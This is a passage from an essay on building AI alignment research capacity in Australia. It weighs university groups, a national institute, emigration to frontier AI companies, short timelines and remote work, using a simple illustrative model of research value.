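A government institute could also worsen the shortage in universities. If a fifth of its possible 35 staff worked on alignment, those seven people would nearly fill two groups of the size that the Sydney grant supports. The new regulator would try to hire some of the same people. Both could offer postdocs on two-year contracts permanent jobs with no teaching and no need to apply, at the end of each project, for funding they have a 12% chance of getting.

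The harm to universities would depend on whom the institute hired. Susan Wei at Monash and Liu at Sydney are among the few senior academics who could plausibly lead an alignment group, and losing either to Canberra would set the universities back by years. A new graduate who joined the institute instead of moving to London would be almost no loss to them. Edmund Lau, for example, joined the British institute after his doctorate at Melbourne, when Australia had no equivalent. If he could have done similar work in Canberra, he would at least have been close enough to supervise Australian students or return to a university post.

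Australian universities have so few alignment researchers that the institute can't recruit many from them. Most of its specialists will have to come from related fields, from short courses such as TARA or from overseas. Some might later become academics, particularly if they keep publishing, since universities appoint people largely on their research record. That move would be much harder if the institute kept its results confidential, so its promise to publish research matters to universities as well as to the public.

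Staff could also work for both a university and the institute. Simon Lucey's part-time professorship at Adelaide shows that an Australian university will let a senior researcher divide their time and still supervise students. The same arrangement with the institute would give students a supervisor who tests frontier models. It would work best in a department that already had a full-time alignment academic, because someone who is there a day or two a week can guide a thesis but will have little time to apply for grants, recruit postdocs and keep a group together.

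## Whether Australian researchers achieve more overseas

Part-time posts and better stipends might keep more alignment researchers in Australia, but the same people might do more good in London or San Francisco. Every departure is a loss for Australian universities, but it is a loss for AI safety worldwide only if the researcher would have achieved more at home.

### The case for leaving

Safety staff at a frontier company can experiment on unreleased models, use far more computing power than academics have, and get advice from some of the most experienced people in the field. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay by a researcher about to join such a team, adds that their findings can be put to use more directly. An academic in Melbourne who finds a flaw in a training method needs someone at the company to read the paper, believe it and change the method, whereas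 inside the company a manager is responsible for making the case for that change.

Australians who have moved to San Francisco tend to recommend it. Swan (2025) interviewed several of them for *An Offer He Couldn't Refuse* in the *Sydney Morning Herald*. Tristan Heywood, who works at OpenAI on making ChatGPT run faster, said such work "would be hard in Australia". Casey Flint, a former investor, used to come home from San Francisco and hear start-up pitches that were six to twelve months out of date there. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic urges his friends to follow him. Heywood did so after Douglas got a job at DeepMind. He quit his own job, studied for three months and joined OpenAI in January 2023.

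These interviews are better evidence that talented graduates are drawn overseas than of what an alignment researcher gains by moving. Heywood and Douglas both work on making models faster or more capable, and the newspaper chose people whose moves had gone well.

### The case for staying

An academic who stays in Australia can train people who would otherwise never have worked on alignment, whereas a company mostly hires people who already have the skills. Five Melbourne doctoral students were among Timaeus's first collaborators, and some of them would presumably have stayed in pure mathematics without Murfet.

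Governments also need local advisers. *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* (Hendry, 2026) reports that in October, companies and AI experts told a parliamentary committee that Australia should build its own AI capability instead of relying on American companies. The companies also wanted government contracts. Two weeks later, Senator Jonathon Duniam demanded to know why Toby Walsh of UNSW, who had complained in an opinion piece that the committee asked American AI executives too few hard questions, hadn't supplied any himself (Brookes, 2026, *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*). Politicians also seem fairly easy to reach. As a test, Kyriacos sent 21 emails and got meetings with four politicians.

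Other countries can follow a small country's decisions. *What are the practical EA career options* is an online discussion started by an Australian who asked what to do outside London and San Francisco. One reply points out that Australia was the first country to require plain packaging for tobacco, and that others followed. But that example is a law, and people can advise lawmakers without running an alignment group, as Walsh does. Good advice requires people who understand alignment research, though only some of them need to do that research.

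Independence is another reason to work at a university. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier and Chandar (2026) warn that society may lose the expertise it needs to govern AI as companies hire professors and students. *Reasons for and against* says that a company may restrict what its staff publish, whom they work with and what they say in public, and that their shares give them a financial interest in its success. However, researchers at Oxford or METR also avoid these constraints, so independence is a reason to avoid the companies but not a reason to live in Australia.

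Universities also give researchers more freedom to choose a subject. According to the same essay, most promising approaches to AI safety began outside the frontier companies, which later adopted them. For example, the non-profit Redwood Research recently pioneered AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Hutter's and Murfet's theories began in universities.

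Finally, an Australian may be harder to replace at home. Freeman, Grundy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Join the Founding Team* that Britain and the United States have established routes into AI safety jobs, while Australia has few candidates, so the gap between a good applicant and the next best is probably wider in Australia. They were encouraging people to apply to the new national institute, so they had a reason to stress this. But the universities' experience supports their argument, since nobody is known to have taken over Hutter's or Murfet's group.

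### A worked illustration

A small model shows how these arguments trade off. Its numbers are invented. Let one unit be the research that someone would produce in a year in Australia. Over five years, staying yields

5 + S,

where S is the value of the students trained. Leaving yields

5 × m × c,

where m is how many times more productive the researcher is overseas, and c is the share of the work there that nobody else would have done.

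If m is 2 and c is 0.5, leaving yields 5 units of research, the same as staying, so training any useful students makes staying better. If c is 0.9, leaving yields 9 units, and the students must be worth 4 units for staying to match it.

| Research from leaving, in units | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.75 | 6.75 |
| m = 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| m = 3 | 3 | 7.5 | 13.5 |

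The model assumes that nobody else would have done any of the Australian research, which favours staying. If others would have done a fifth of it, staying yields only 4 units plus the students, who must then be worth 5 for staying to match leaving when m is 2 and c is 0.9. An Australian group that repeated the companies' experiments on weaker models would contribute even less. A commenter on *Reasons for and against* similarly complains that many safety researchers outside the companies do the same kinds of work as those inside.

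### How large the gains are

AI agents now do a lot of the work inside the companies. Frazier and Chandar cite an OpenAI figure that the median researcher there gets 3.1 days of work from agents for every day of human labour, using models months ahead of the public ones. Researchers in Australia have agents too, so this figure alone doesn't give m. If their agents did two days' work for every human day, the total would be 3 days in Australia and 4.1 at OpenAI, and m would be about 1.4. Days of work are also a crude measure of progress, since an agent can spend many of them on a bad idea.

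The essay's commenters disagree about how much else a company adds. One, who has worked in a frontier company, says that its software allows bigger experiments but makes small ones more inconvenient. Another replies that companies have so much computing per researcher that their staff can run more small experiments too. By comparison, some teams at Microsoft had the equivalent of about two V100s, the old model that accounts for most of Gadi's GPUs. Both commenters agree that computing and expert colleagues greatly speed up research. So m is probably well above 1 for experiments on large models and closer to 1 for theory, where colleagues would be the main gain.

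The value of c depends on who else would have taken the job. *Reasons for and against* says that far more people want to join frontier safety teams than the companies can hire, and that the next-best candidate may or may not be much worse. If that candidate would have achieved 80% as much, c is 0.2, and someone who became twice as productive by leaving would add only 2 units in five years. For c to reach 0.9, the next-best candidate would have to achieve almost nothing, or the job would have to stay empty. That could be true for someone who invented a method the company wants to use, but it is unlikely for a new graduate in a popular role.

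This probably makes c too low, because the runner-up may do useful alignment work elsewhere, and that work is part of what the emigrant adds by taking the job. One commenter thinks money outside the companies is too scarce for this to happen often. On that view, a researcher who turns down a company and wins a charitable safety grant may displace another safety researcher. But an alignment researcher who wins an ARC grant displaces few others in the field, because most of the competing proposals are on other subjects.

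None of these sources measures replaceability. The estimates of c are impressions from people who have had to make the choice themselves. A researcher with a job offer could get a better estimate by asking the employer how close the runner-up was.

### Whether emigrants come back or help from abroad

Only one of the eight people traced from the ANU and Melbourne groups is known to have a later job in Australia. Jay Bailey, a former software engineer from Brisbane, spent eighteen months at the UK AI Security Institute and now works for Arcadia Impact, another British employer. Good Ancestors evidently thought that some emigrants might return, since it timed its information sessions about jobs at Australia's national institute to suit people in America and Europe, and offered advice on moving back.

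Emigrants also help without returning. Hutter and Murfet both took part in the 2025 programme in Sydney, and Timaeus helps pay for Liam Carroll's post at the Gradient Institute. Suppose an emigrant could co-supervise students or find them good placements, and that this provided a quarter of the value of supervising them in person. With m at 2 and c at 0.9, the students would then have to be worth 5.3 units, rather than 4, to justify staying.

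### Short timelines and the four-year PhD

In 2018 Jan Leike, who had gone from ANU to DeepMind, recommended a PhD in machine learning to anyone in a position to do one. He said his safety team most needed people with that degree or equivalent experience (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*). Someone who started a PhD at once and finished in four years would have graduated in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

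A student who starts in early 2027 will finish in early 2031. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) thinks AI agents smarter than any person may exist within a couple of years, which would be before that student finishes the thesis.

Extending the model shows how much this matters. Suppose alignment research is useful only until very powerful AI arrives. A supervisor always has two students, each taking four years, and every graduate then produces one unit a year. With m at 2 and c at 0.9, leaving gains 0.8 of a unit a year. The last column gives the share of students who would have to be new to the field (people who would not have entered it without this supervisor) for staying to be as good as leaving.

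| Years until powerful AI | Units gained by leaving | Years worked by graduates | Share of students who must be new to the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 | Impossible (200%) |
| 10 | 8 | 16 | 50% |
| 15 | 12 | 42 | 29% |

With five years left, the first two graduates work for only a year each, and staying achieves less than moving even if both are new to the field. With fifteen years, three pairs graduate and the first pair works for eleven years. If the three dates are equally likely, moving gains an average of 8 units and staying produces an average of 20 graduate years, so 40% of the students would need to be new to the field for staying to break even. Most of those graduate years come from the fifteen-year case. Anyone who thinks an early arrival would be the most dangerous should give the five-year case more weight.

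The table leaves out research that students do before they graduate. If each student produces a quarter of a unit a year, five years of supervision adds 2.5 units, and staying produces more than leaving, 4.5 units to 4, assuming all the students are new to the field. A supervisor who expects powerful AI soon should therefore choose projects that give useful results in the first year. A student who expects the same has good reason to consider a shorter route than a PhD. Douglas applied to PhD programmes in 2020 and was rejected, but DeepMind later recruited him after noticing his independent research.

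### Bengio's appeal

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio addressed an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He accepts that company staff have far more information and resources than outsiders, but argues that their safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the claim that each company must get to powerful AI first because its rivals would use it less responsibly.

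Benton had left Anthropic's safety team a few weeks earlier to join METR. He writes that many of his former colleagues feel trapped, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. The first concern is the replaceability argument again, used as a reason to stay at a company. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a forum post, rejects that argument for safety jobs too, on the grounds that a frontier company's main product is research that speeds up the development of more capable models.

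In the model, that harm would be subtracted from the gain from leaving. With m at 2 and c at 0.9, a harm of 4 units would cancel the gain from joining a company. People who disagree about Bengio's letter mostly disagree about the size of this harm, which is even harder to estimate than c. A commenter on *Reasons for and against* thinks concerned staff do more good inside, because they make their colleagues take the risks a little more seriously. *Reasons for and against* itself warns that influencing colleagues is probably much harder than newcomers expect, and notes that many safety-focused employees left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence in its leaders.

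Bengio's alternative is LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. It has C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), and Bengio says it now lacks time and people. Critics cited in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* argue that his approach may come too late because frontier models are advancing so quickly and cost so much to match.

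Government institutes are another alternative. A former DeepMind researcher wrote on the UK AISI website that he expected to have much more impact there than in a company's safety team. In *Reflections on AISI*, he calls it his favourite job so far, but says he is leaving for family reasons and will start a non-profit alignment group in the San Francisco Bay Area. AISI's *Announcing our San Francisco office* says the institute opened the office partly to hire more people. If an employer in London needs a base in San Francisco to recruit, an employer in Canberra will find recruiting even harder.

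Bengio's letter gives Australians a reason to choose Montreal, London or METR over Anthropic or OpenAI. It gives them much less reason to stay in Australia, which has no equivalent of LawZero. It might still persuade someone who already has a university post in Australia to stay, because it makes a company's offer less attractive.

### Remote work, joint appointments and visits

Some researchers can live in Australia and work for an organisation overseas. One person in the careers discussion worked from Sydney for their first month at Open Philanthropy, with colleagues in Britain and America. Scheduling meetings was hard but manageable. However, the charity evaluator GiveWell required staff to be within three hours of Pacific Time, which ruled out Sydney.

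Researchers in Sydney share more working hours with California than with Britain. In December, 9 am to 5 pm in San Francisco is 4 am to noon the next day in Sydney, so two people working nine to five in their own cities overlap for three hours. In June they overlap for one. Working hours in Sydney and London don't overlap at any time of year. Limited overlap matters less to a theorist who needs one long conversation a week than to an engineer whose experiments depend on a team.

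Not every employer lets staff work remotely from Australia. The UK institute offers staff a choice of seven British cities but allows only occasional remote work abroad. Australia's institute hires only citizens, but lets them work from anywhere in the country. Kyriacos's organisation advertised remote jobs and ran online sessions with hiring managers. One session, for the non-profit LawAI, contributed to more than 65 applications from the region. LawAI works on law, so these applications are weak evidence about technical researchers, but they suggest that many people in the region would take an overseas safety job if they could get one.

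A researcher can stay in Australia by working remotely for an overseas non-profit, but this doesn't create a university group because the non-profit can't enrol doctoral students. A joint appointment could solve this by combining the remote job with a part-time chair at an Australian university. Bengio similarly combines his work at LawZero with a professorship at the Université de Montréal, although both are in the same city.

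In the model, splitting five years equally between the two jobs yields 2.5 units of research at home and 4.5 overseas (with m at 2 and c at 0.9), or 7 in all. If supervising the students full-time adds 4 units, staying and leaving both yield 9, and the joint appointment beats them if half-time supervision adds more than half as much as full-time. If it adds three-quarters as much, the joint appointment yields 10. This seems achievable, since students don't need a supervisor every day, but two half-time jobs often become more work than one full-time job. The post would also need real authority, such as the power to hire, which Hutter's honorary position at ANU doesn't give him.

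Visits are cheaper and need much less negotiation. The 2022 MATS programme that Bailey attended had 31 fellows and seven mentors, with five weeks online and eight in Berkeley, according to MATS's *Jay Bailey*. Eight weeks is about 4% of a four-year doctorate. A student from Brisbane or Perth could spend that time meeting the people working on the same problem and learning which questions they think are worth answering, then finish the degree at home. A lecturer could make a similar visit on sabbatical and keep their students.
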